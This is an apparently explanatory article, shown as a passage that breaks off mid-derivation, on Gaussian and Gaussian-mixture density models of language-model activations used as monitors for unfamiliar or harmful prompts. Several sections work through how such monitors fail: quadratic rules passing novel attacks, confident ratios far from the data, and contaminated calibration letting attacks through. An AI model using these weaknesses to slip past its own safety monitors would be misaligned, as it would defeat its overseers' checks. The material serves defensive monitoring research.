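# Gaussian and Gaussian-mixture density models as detectors of out-of-distribution and harmful activations

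## What does a density model of activations do?

A density model of activations is a probability distribution fitted to the internal numbers of a neural network. It assigns a likelihood to the numbers that any new input produces. Developers use unusually low or high likelihoods to flag inputs that may be unfamiliar or harmful, and in some systems to switch on a correction to the network's behaviour. The usual choices are a Gaussian, which is the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of several Gaussians.

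### Activations, layers and pooling

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) represents a prompt of *n* tokens at a fixed layer as *n* activations, each a vector of length *d*. In LLaMA3-8B, a mid-sized open model, *d* is 4,096. The model already computes these vectors to answer, so a detector that reuses them adds only its own computation, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out.

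The developer has to choose which layer's activations to model. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used a mid-to-late layer (layer 25 in LLaMA3-8B), reasoning that safety-relevant features have formed by then but the activations are not yet specialised for predicting the next word. They did not tune this choice against detection results. In the image classifiers that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, however, early layers often gave better scores for detecting anomalies than the final layer.

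The developer also has to turn many token vectors into one score per prompt, which is called pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the common options. Last-token pooling keeps only the final activation, which can summarise the whole text because it draws on every earlier token. Mean pooling averages all the activations, which dilutes a signal that appears in only a few. Max pooling keeps the largest value, which preserves a brief signal but is more sensitive to outliers. Dilution matters most in long prompts, where a harmful request may fill a few lines out of thousands, so Kramár and colleagues built detectors that keep the highest-scoring tokens.

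A detector can pool the activations across tokens and score the result, or score each token and pool the scores. With averaging, the order makes no difference for a linear score, but it matters for a Gaussian because the log-density is quadratic in the activation. Two extreme tokens on opposite sides of the mean cancel out in the averaged activation, but both lower the averaged log-density.

The choice of pooling rule had a modest average effect in *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), which compared 19 rules on 17 concepts and three models. The best rule reached a mean AUROC (the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token, while changing the method of building the concept direction changed AUROC by about 0.15. On concepts of medium difficulty, the gap between the two pooling rules widened to between 0.042 and 0.113. A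 mismatch between fitting and scoring can reduce AUROC by a similar amount. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token did worse in all six cases when applied to every token and scored by the maximum, by up to 0.10 AUROC. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) gives a reason to prefer averages. The mean over response tokens and the final response token did about equally well on familiar data, but the mean did better on data further from the training set. All of these comparisons used linear detectors. A density model depends on the spread of the activations as well as their average position, and both can differ between the last token and the rest, so we expect it to be at least as sensitive to a mismatch.

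### What to fit the density to

The oldest design fits the density to ordinary data alone and flags whatever is unlikely under it. Chen and colleagues gathered about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested several detectors of this kind, including a Gaussian and a Gaussian mixture. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) describes a much smaller detector, which starts from 200 safe prompts and finds the main direction along which their activations vary. It reduces each new prompt to its angle from that direction and scores the angle with a one-dimensional Gaussian fitted to the safe angles. Harmful prompts lay at larger angles than safe ones in one small Qwen model and at smaller angles in another. The Gaussian flags unusual angles on either side, whereas a rule that flagged only large angles would have failed on the second model.

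A developer can instead fit the density to concept-present data alone (examples that contain the property to detect) and flag inputs whose activations are likely under it. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for text-to-image models in *Gaussian Core LoRA*. They collect prompts that contain an unwanted concept such as violence, average each prompt's token features, reduce the dimension of the averages and fit a Gaussian mixture to them. For a new prompt, they compute responsibilities, the probability that each component of the mixture produced it. Responsibilities always sum to one, so even a harmless prompt can be confidently assigned to a violence component. They therefore add a support test, which requires the prompt to be close enough to at least one component by Mahalanobis distance (distance measured in units of the data's own spread) before their correction takes full effect.

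The remaining design compares a density fitted to concept-present data with one fitted to concept-absent data. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) applies it to single entries of the activation vector, which the paper calls neurons. In its concept-removal experiments, *GAPS* uses 700 examples with an unwanted concept and 700 without, and fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to each neuron's values in each group. During generation, it adjusts a neuron only when the neuron's current value is more likely under the unwanted group's Gaussian. With equal prior odds, this is equivalent to checking whether the log-likelihood ratio, the unwanted group's log-density minus the other group's, is above zero.

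### The contrast with a linear probe

Most activation detectors are linear probes rather than density models. Alain and Bengio introduced these probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network makes separable. A probe computes *w·x + b*, a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. Training on labelled examples of both classes sets the weights *w* so that a flat boundary separates the two classes as well as possible.

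The probe's score depends only on position along *w*. An activation can move any distance at right angles to *w*, far outside the training data, without changing the score. Moving it along *w* raises the score without limit. Deeper classifiers have a related problem. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its top prediction an average probability of 91%.

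A density model can be fitted to ordinary data without any harmful examples. If the model is a Gaussian, likelihood eventually falls with distance in every direction. A density fitted to examples where a concept is present also falls off beyond those examples, whereas a probe's score would keep rising.

Comparing two densities has much of the same weakness as a linear probe, because the result can be confident even for activations far from both. Suppose harmless activations follow a one-dimensional Gaussian centred at 0 and harmful ones a Gaussian centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then 2*x* − 2, which is a linear probe. At *x* = 20 the ratio is 38, which means near-certainty that the input is harmful, although the point is 18 standard deviations from the nearer centre and very unlikely under either density. Unlike with a probe, the developer can also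 check each density separately and reject the comparison when both are tiny.

Density models do not outperform supervised probes when good labels exist. On the five larger models that Chen and colleagues tested, a supervised probe led the unsupervised methods by roughly 0.04 to 0.08 AUROC.

### Which examples a developer has

The argument for the weaker detector is that safe examples are easier to collect than unsafe ones. Any deployed system produces plenty of ordinary traffic every day, whereas unsafe examples are scarce and a collection of them goes out of date. Chen and colleagues point to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and to harmful behaviours absent from any labelled set. A probe trained on old attacks may generalise poorly to new ones.

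The other obstacle is the labour of collecting examples. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) chose methods that need no out-of-domain examples, because users phrase requests in so many ways that a representative set takes a lot of work to collect. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) classify methods by what data the developer has, and consider it more realistic to have a few out-of-distribution examples than many. A team that has just learned of a new attack might have a few dozen transcripts of it. These may be enough to show roughly where the attack lies among the activations, but they are a small sample for learning everything that separates it from normal use.

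### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the fitting set. Whether it is harmful depends on the request it contains, and neither property implies the other.

One of Chen and colleagues' detectors measures distance from clusters of safe examples. On Qwen3-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.915. This fell to 0.386 when they counted two harmless datasets that were missing from their safe data among the harmless inputs. The two datasets were HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short everyday passage, and a set of ordinary conversations with a helpful assistant. An AUROC of 0.386 is worse than chance, meaning that harmless inputs outscored harmful ones more often than not. On LLaMA3-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.712.

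Requests for help with a cyberattack can be harmful without looking unusual. Kramár and colleagues chose this domain partly because its harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable questions from people defending their own systems, and more loosely resemble ordinary programming requests. They did not test density models, but one fitted to everyday traffic would probably not assign low density to such prompts.

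Even unfamiliarity is hard to detect when an input closely resembles the fitting data. In Podolskiy and colleagues' tests on a dialogue system that could send text messages, the detector wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's message. We therefore think of a model fitted to ordinary data as a detector of unfamiliarity, which developers use as a proxy for harm. The proxy works to the extent that the fitting data covers harmless use and real attacks fall outside it. Fitting the model to data that contains the harmful concept ties the score more closely to harm, but the model then misses harms that resemble none of the examples.

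### How to count a detector's successes

Suppose a detector scores 20 harmful prompts, the positives, and 100 harmless ones, the negatives. That makes 2,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. If the harmful prompt has the higher score in 1,800 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

AUROC involves no threshold, but a working detector needs one. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts, the developer lowers the threshold until 19 of the 20 score above it. If 30 of the 100 harmless prompts also score above it, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR@95TPR) is 30%. The developer may prefer to set the false-positive rate first. If a stricter threshold flags 5 of the 100 harmless prompts and 12 of the 20 harmful ones, the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate is 60%.

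Of the three figures, AUROC usually makes a detector look best. The Gaussian mixture that Chen and colleagues fitted on LLaMA3-8B had an AUROC of 0.906 but caught only 38% of unsafe inputs at a 5% false-positive rate. Harmful prompts are rare in real traffic, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, then among 100,000 prompts the detector in our example, at its stricter threshold, would catch 60 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 4,995 false alarms.

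Some older papers, including *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and the work of Lee and colleagues, treat familiar inputs as positive, so their false positives are unfamiliar images that the detector accepted. Swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged but changes FPR@95TPR, so readers need to check which class counts as positive before comparing FPR@95TPR between papers. For one simple baseline on a dataset of dialogue requests, Podolskiy and colleagues report an FPR@95TPR of 31.7% under one convention and 43.9% under the other.

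### From image classifiers to language models

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline used the classifier's top probability as a measure of familiarity. It worked better than the 91% result for noise might suggest, because unfamiliar inputs still tended to get lower probabilities than familiar ones. In 2018, Lee and colleagues measured familiarity from the internal features of a trained image classifier instead. They averaged the features over the positions in the image and fitted one Gaussian per class, with separate means and a shared covariance matrix. A new image's score was its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

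Their best-known comparison used a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with images from another collection, LSUN, as the unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, their method detected 90.9% of the LSUN images, compared with 45.6% for the previous best method. Not all of that gain came from the Gaussians, because the full method also combined scores from several layers and nudged each image slightly before scoring it. They tuned these additions on 1,000 images from LSUN itself. When they tuned on artificially perturbed training images instead, their method detected 56.6%, compared with 31.6% for the earlier method under the same restriction. In a separate test with a simpler set of photographs, the distance alone detected 54.5% of unfamiliar images, while the earlier method detected 86.6%.

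Podolskiy and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to recognise requests that a dialogue system could not handle. On a dataset with 150 kinds of request, the distance, computed on features from the pre-trained text model RoBERTa, reached an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 97.1% for the same network's top probability. They attribute the result to training the network further on the known requests, which gathered each kind into a tight cluster. Lang and colleagues cite later work in which pre-trained models without this further training did better when the unfamiliar text came from a very different source. Chen and colleagues' Gaussian baseline does not use classes of request, and measures a single distance from all the safe activations taken together in a general-purpose model.

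## How does one Gaussian score an activation?

A Gaussian fitted to activations has two parameters. The mean μ is the average activation in the fitting set. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each entry of the activation varies and how each pair of entries varies together. For a new activation *x* of length *d*, the log-density is

log *p*(*x*) = −½ (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) − ½ log |Σ| − (*d*/2) log 2π

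The determinant |Σ| grows with the volume that the distribution covers. The determinant and the last term are the same for every activation, so only the first term differs between activations. The quantity (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance, *D*², from the mean. The log-density is therefore −½*D*² up to a constant, and the activations with the lowest density are exactly those with the largest Mahalanobis distance.

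When the entries are uncorrelated, *D*² is the sum of each entry's squared deviation from the mean divided by that entry's variance. When they are correlated, the same formula works after rotating the axes to the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions along which the data are uncorrelated. Dividing by the variance removes the units, so if one entry grows tenfold in every activation, its variance grows a hundredfold and *D*² stays the same. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which describes a detector built from safe text alone, reports that safe and toxic text separate far better when the distance takes the safe data's covariance into account.

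Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, used this log-density to find ungrammatical sentences. They fitted one Gaussian to the token activations at each layer of three language models and scored a sentence by adding up the negative log-densities of its tokens. In pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, the unacceptable one scored higher 83.0% of the time with RoBERTa's best layer. They chose a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the fewest further assumptions. Gaussian mixtures and other forms of covariance did not significantly improve the results. In the lower layers, however, the score mostly tracked how rare a word was, because common words lay near the centre of the Gaussian and rare words at its edge.

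### Two Gaussians with a shared covariance

Suppose activations have only two entries. The concept-absent mean is (0, 0) and the concept-present mean is (2, 1). In both groups, the entries are uncorrelated, and the first entry has variance 4 while the second has variance 0.25. The activation (3, 0) is 3 units from the absent mean and 1.41 units from the present mean, so by Euclidean distance the concept seems to be present.

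The activation's squared Mahalanobis distance is 3²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 2.25 from the absent mean and 1²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 4.25 from the present mean, so the activation now looks like a case without the concept. The gap of 1 in the second entry adds more to the distance than the gap of 3 in the first because it is two standard deviations rather than one and a half.

The log-likelihood ratio is half the difference between the squared distances, ½(2.25 − 4.25) = −1 nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7, so the activation is about 2.7 times as likely under the absent Gaussian as under the present one.

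With a shared covariance, the ratio is always a linear function of the activation. Both log-densities contain the term −½*x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x*, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The determinants cancel too. What remains is *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*, with

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) and *b* = −½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀)

where μ₁ is the present mean and μ₀ the absent mean. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) gives this derivation for language-model activations projected into a smaller space. In the example, *w* is (0.5, 4) and *b* is −2.5, so the second entry gets eight times the weight of the first. A rule that picks the nearer mean by Euclidean distance would use the weights (2, 1) instead.

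If the two Gaussians describe the data correctly, the log-likelihood ratio reaches an AUROC of 0.94 in this example, while the Euclidean rule reaches only 0.81 because it uses different weights.

This is the same kind of rule as a linear probe. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) points out that logistic regression, a common way of training such a probe, assumes the same linear form but fits the weights directly, without assuming how the activations are distributed. The Gaussian method instead computes the weights from two means and a covariance matrix. This avoids searching for a boundary but relies on the Gaussian assumption, so a developer who doubts that assumption can train the probe instead.

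To turn the log-likelihood ratio into a probability, the developer adds the log of the prior odds. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, that term is about −6.9, so the log-likelihood ratio has to exceed 6.9 nats before the prompt is more likely harmful than not.

### Why a ratio needs a support test

As the earlier one-dimensional example showed, a ratio can strongly favour one group even when the activation fits neither. The activation (20, 10) has a ratio of 0.5 × 20 + 4 × 10 − 2.5 = 47.5 nats in favour of "present", yet its squared distance is 500 from the absent mean and 405 from the present mean. In two dimensions, the probability that a draw from a Gaussian has a squared distance above *t* from its mean is e^(−*t*/2), which is about 10⁻⁸⁸ for *t* = 405.

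A support test would reject this activation before the ratio was used. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes such a test for a guardrail, a model that screens prompts for safety. The test fits a safe and an unsafe mean with a shared covariance, measures a new prompt's distance to each mean, and flags the prompt as out-of-distribution if both distances exceed a threshold. The point (3, 0) passes such a test easily, since about 32% of draws from the absent Gaussian lie further out.

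### Separate covariances

If each group has its own covariance matrix, the squared terms no longer cancel and the ratio becomes

½*D*₀² − ½*D*₁² + ½ log(|Σ₀| / |Σ₁|)

where *D*₀ and *D*₁ are the distances from the absent and present means. The boundary between the groups is now a curved surface, as *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) shows, and can be an ellipse around one of them. *TrajGuard* (2026) fits separate Gaussians of this kind to benign and malicious activations, after reducing their dimension.

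Harmful and harmless activations can differ greatly in spread. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, the angles of harmful prompts had a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians, compared with about 0.27 for safe ones. All the harmful prompts came from one benchmark, AdvBench, so their small spread may partly reflect how similar those prompts are. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the safe angles averaged 1.17 radians and the harmful ones 1.80. If a developer used these rounded figures to fit a Gaussian to each group, rather than only to the safe angles, the harmful Gaussian would have the higher density only between about 1.71 and 1.90 radians.

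An angle of 2.0 is even further from the safe average than the typical harmful prompt is, but the ratio would still favour "safe" by 15 nats. This is because 2.0 is nearly seven standard deviations from the centre of the narrow harmful Gaussian and only three from the centre of the wide safe one. Far from both groups, the wider Gaussian assigns the higher density. A quadratic rule can therefore pass a new attack that differs slightly from the old ones, even though a detector fitted only to safe data would flag it.

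Comparing the two distances without the determinant term can also give badly wrong results in high dimensions. Take two Gaussians with the same mean in 4,096 dimensions, one 10% wider than the other in every direction. A typical draw from the narrow Gaussian is closer to the wide one in Mahalanobis distance, which shifts the log-likelihood ratio about 355 nats towards the wide Gaussian. The determinant term shifts it 390 nats back, so the correct ratio favours the narrow Gaussian by 35 nats.

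Sharing one covariance can also hurt performance when the groups' covariances differ. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) compares several rules on simulated data from three Gaussian classes, each with its own covariance. The linear rule, which uses a shared covariance, had the worst discrimination and calibration. The simulation had only four dimensions, however. A separate covariance for each group doubles what the developer has to estimate, and with few examples the estimates become unstable.

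### Diagonal covariance

A full covariance matrix for an activation with 4,096 entries contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. A diagonal matrix keeps only the 4,096 variances and treats all correlations as zero. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a diagonal matrix. It takes the change in the last token's activation from one layer to the next, divides each entry's deviation by that entry's standard deviation, and computes the length of the resulting vector.

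The diagonal version cannot detect activations that break a correlation. Suppose two entries each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Values of 1.5 and −1.5 are each ordinary, but the combination (1.5, −1.5) almost never occurs. The diagonal version gives this point a *D*² of 4.5, the same as (1.5, 1.5). With the full matrix, its *D*² is 45, compared with 2.4 for (1.5, 1.5).

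### Why typical activations lie far from the mean

In thousands of dimensions, almost no activations lie near the mean, though they cluster around it in two dimensions. After rotation and scaling, *D*² is a sum of *d* squared standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-square distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so *D*² has mean *d* and standard deviation √(2*d*). For *d* = 4,096, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is only 90.5, so nearly every draw is between about 62 and 66 Mahalanobis units from the mean.

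The mean has a *D*² of 0, which is 45 standard deviations below the average *D*². Density is still highest at the mean, where it is e²⁰⁴⁸ times that of a typical draw. But draws almost never land near the mean, because density is probability per unit of volume and the region around the mean has very little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 4,096 dimensions divides its volume by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) shows this effect with 2,000 draws from a 40-dimensional Gaussian, all of which lie far from the mean.

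A test that flags only low density therefore accepts activations that the Gaussian would almost never produce. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) tried to explain such a failure in much larger density models. One trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. The researchers proposed flagging any input whose log-density is too far from the average in either direction. For a Gaussian, this means checking whether ½|*D*² − *d*| is too large. The test caught several of the known failures, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model.

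The same problem occurs with Gaussians fitted to network features. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the Mahalanobis distance in many image classifiers increased with the length of the feature vector, so unfamiliar images with short feature vectors got small distances and went undetected. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, which helps explain why simple detectors can miss inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

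Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussian improved detection consistently across 44 classifiers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) takes this as evidence that the distance itself was sound but the distribution of the raw features didn't suit it. The scaling discards each vector's length, so it would hide any anomaly that appears only in the length.

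A two-sided test is useful when anomalies might produce unusually small distances. Blank or repetitive inputs might produce them, and a mismatch in pooling would too. If a developer fits the Gaussian to single tokens but scores the average of ten roughly independent tokens, the expected *D*² falls to a tenth of its usual value, and a one-sided test would accept every such average. If the anomalies are known to lie further out, the lower limit wastes part of the false-positive allowance. With a 5% allowance, a two-sided test would normally place its upper limit at the 97.5th percentile instead of the 95th.

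An activation can pass a two-sided test on *D*² and still be out-of-distribution. For example, an activation 64 standard deviations from the mean along one eigenvector, and exactly average along all the others, has a *D*² of 4,096. That total is typical for a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, even though such a large deviation along one eigenvector is extremely unlikely.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

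Concentration also makes small differences hard to detect. A shift of *s* standard deviations along one direction adds *s*² to the expected *D*², but the standard deviation of *D*² is already about 90 when *d* is 4,096. An activation therefore has to move about 9.5 standard deviations along that direction to raise the expected *D*² by one standard deviation of *D*².

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found this problem in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with different classes. The CIFAR-10 images differed from the CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions with the most variance. They were similar along the remaining directions, which contributed enough to the sum to obscure the difference. The AUROC for telling the two sets apart was about 75%.

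Their fix was to subtract a second distance. They fitted one background Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the classes, and defined the relative Mahalanobis distance as

*D*²(class) − *D*²

taking the smallest value over the classes as the score. Along directions where the classes do not differ, the two Gaussians are nearly identical and their contributions cancel. The AUROC rose to about 81%. In a simulation where familiar and unfamiliar data differed along a single direction, it rose from 83% to 100%.

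The benefit of subtracting the background depends on the features. With a pre-trained BERT model and a dataset of dialogue requests, it raised the AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0%. After the model was trained further on the known requests, the plain distance reached 97.9% and the relative distance 97.6%. The paper suggests that this training had already removed most of the uninformative variation.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) extended the method to text-generating models, which have no classes. For a model that summarises BBC articles, they fitted one Gaussian to the averaged activations of BBC articles and a background Gaussian to those of a broad sample of web pages. Adding the background Gaussian raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 on input articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. On casual dialogues,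 which look much less like news, the plain distance already reached 0.995.

Logistic regression trained to separate the BBC articles from the web pages did even better on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, at 0.997. The relative distance better ranked texts by unfamiliarity, placing other news between BBC articles and dialogues, whereas the logistic regression scores largely overlapped. In a translation model, subtracting the background lowered the AUROC for legal texts from 0.511 to 0.389. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set, which may be why every method performed poorly on them.

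The relative distance is a log-likelihood ratio multiplied by −2, apart from a constant that comes from the determinants. Because of this constant, a relative distance of zero doesn't mean the two densities are equal, and the developer should choose the threshold from data. The relative distance also shares the main weakness of ratios, which is that an activation far outside the training data gets a value near zero if it lies along a direction where the background and class Gaussians agree.

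Whether that matters depends on where the anomalies lie. In the CIFAR-100 classifier, they showed most clearly in the directions that vary most, but *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that in language models the clearest signs of misbehaviour were in entries that normally vary little. These results do not contradict each other, because the language-model study looked at changes between layers and the classifier study looked at features near the output. They do mean that a developer cannot assume the low-variance directions are noise.

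### Setting the threshold

To use the distance as a detector, the developer must choose a cut-off. If the activations are Gaussian, the developer can calculate one from the chi-square distribution without further data. In two dimensions, for example, 5% of ordinary activations have a *D*² above 5.99. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) uses this method to look for updates that plant a backdoor in a classifier. It summarises each update as a vector with one entry per class, computes the squared distance from earlier clean updates, and flags the update if that distance exceeds the chosen chi-square quantile.

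The calculation assumes that the data are Gaussian and that the fitted mean and covariance are accurate. In high dimensions, even small errors in the fit make it inaccurate. For *d* = 4,096, the 95% cut-off is about 4,246, less than 4% above the average. If the true variances are 5% larger than the fitted ones, the detector flags about 72% of ordinary activations instead of 5%.

Real features can depart from a Gaussian by more than this. Müller and Hein compared the features of several image classifiers with the Gaussians fitted to them, and found that the features had much heavier tails in the classifiers where the Mahalanobis distance worked badly. For one of these classifiers, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones. For a classifier whose features were close to Gaussian, such a threshold accepted 31.3% of unfamiliar images.

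A safer method is to score ordinary examples that were not used to fit the Gaussian and set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of their scores. This does not assume that the activations are Gaussian. The examples must be separate because the covariance adapts to the fitting set, which makes distances in that set too small. *TrajGuard* takes the 90th percentile of distances within its fitting set, but uses this cut-off only for choosing layers and for analysis. When examples are too scarce to set some aside, a developer can leave out one at a time, fit the Gaussian to the rest and score the one left out, as *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* does to calibrate its threshold.

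Conformal calibration adds a guarantee to the held-out method. For a new activation, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compute

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of held-out calibration examples. Flagging activations with p at or below 0.05 then gives a false-positive rate of at most 5% on average. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new ordinary activation could have arrived in any order with equal probability. It fails when the traffic changes after calibration. It does not require the Gaussian to fit well, and a poor fit costs missed anomalies instead of extra false alarms.

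With *n* calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a detector with a 1% false-positive target needs at least 99 examples before it can flag anything. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) proposes ways to use all examples for calibration when few are available.

"On average" here means over many possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, use a known result that the true false-positive rate for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 examples and a 5% target, the rate's standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and about 44% of calibration sets give a true rate above 5%. With 9,999 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 points. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter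 correction that keeps the true rate at or below the target for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but it detects fewer outliers.

A developer might combine the p-values from many activations to decide whether a whole batch of traffic looks unusual. Fisher's test, a standard way to do this, assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same calibration set. With three times as many new activations as calibration examples, the test raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

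Calibration data taken from live traffic may already contain attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that this usually makes the detector raise fewer false alarms than the target allows and miss more outliers. For example, suppose attacks make up 5% of the calibration set and all score above the ordinary examples. If a developer sets the cut-off to flag the top 2% of the set, the cut-off falls among the attacks, and the detector misses about three-fifths of similar attacks in future.

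## How much can be fitted from few examples?

Fitting a Gaussian to *d*-dimensional activations requires estimating *d* numbers for the mean and *d*(*d* + 1)/2 for the covariance matrix. For LLaMA3-8B, *d* is 4,096, so the covariance has 8,390,656 entries to estimate. One hundred activations contain only 409,600 numbers, which is enough to estimate the mean roughly but leaves about 20 unknown covariance entries for every number observed.

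The covariance matrix estimated from those 100 activations also has no inverse. The 100 deviations from the mean sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the other 99, and they span at most 99 directions. The estimated variance is zero along at least 3,997 other directions, and computing the Mahalanobis distance would require dividing by that zero.

### Below the limit, every fitting example gets the same score

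A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and gives every other direction a weight of zero. The formula then returns a number for any activation, but it returns the same number for every example in the fitting set, whatever the data.

To prove this, let *X* be the *n* × *d* matrix whose rows are the deviations of the *n* examples from their mean. The covariance, dividing by *n*, is *S* = *X*ᵀ*X*/*n*. The squared distance of example *i* is the *i*-th diagonal entry of

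*X S*⁺ *X*ᵀ = *n* · *X*(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁺*X*ᵀ = *n* · *H*

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. The matrix *H* projects vectors of length *n* onto the space that the columns of *X* span. Each column sums to zero, so this space lies within the set of vectors whose entries sum to zero, which has *n* − 1 dimensions. If *n* is at most *d* + 1 and the examples are in general position (no duplicates, no three on a line, and so on), *X* has rank *n* − 1 and its columns fill that whole set. Projecting a vector onto the set just subtracts the average of its entries, so

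*H* = *I* − (1/*n*)**11**ᵀ

where **1** is a column of ones. Every diagonal entry of *H* is 1 − 1/*n*, and every squared distance is therefore *n*(1 − 1/*n*) = *n* − 1.

Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove the same result with the covariance divided by *n* − 1, which makes the constant (*n* − 1)²/*n*. They also show that every pair of examples is equally far apart, so any three points form an equilateral triangle and any four a regular tetrahedron. A developer therefore cannot use these distances to find a mislabelled example or an outlier in the fitting set.

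New activations get varying scores, but on a different scale from the fitting examples. If ordinary activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions, a new one would have an average squared distance of about 2.5, compared with 99 for each of the 100 fitting examples. The distance is so small because the pseudo-inverse leaves out 3,997 directions and the fitted variance in the other 99 is about forty times too large. A threshold based on the fitting examples' scores would therefore flag almost nothing.

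Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much estimating the covariance from few examples worsens a real detector. They trained RoBERTa, whose activations have 768 entries, on five examples of each kind of request in a dialogue dataset, 60 in total. With a covariance computed from those 60 examples, the Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar requests with an AUROC of 85.0%. When they kept the network and recomputed only the covariance, using about 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 98.9%. Training the network on the full dataset as well raised it to 99.8%. Most of the gap between 85.0% and 99.8% therefore came from the covariance estimate rather than the network's training.

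### Above the limit, the fitting set looks too good

With more than *d* + 1 examples, the covariance is invertible, but the distances on the fitting set are still too small because an unusual example widens the covariance in its own direction.

Take *d* = 50, *n* = 100 and Gaussian data, and divide the covariance by *n* − 1. The average squared distance on the fitting set is exactly (*n* − 1)*d*/*n* = 49.5, close to the 50 that the true mean and covariance would give. For a new activation from the same distribution, the squared distance follows a scaled *F* distribution:

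*D*² ~ [*d*(*n*² − 1) / (*n*(*n* − *d*))] · *F*(*d*, *n* − *d*)

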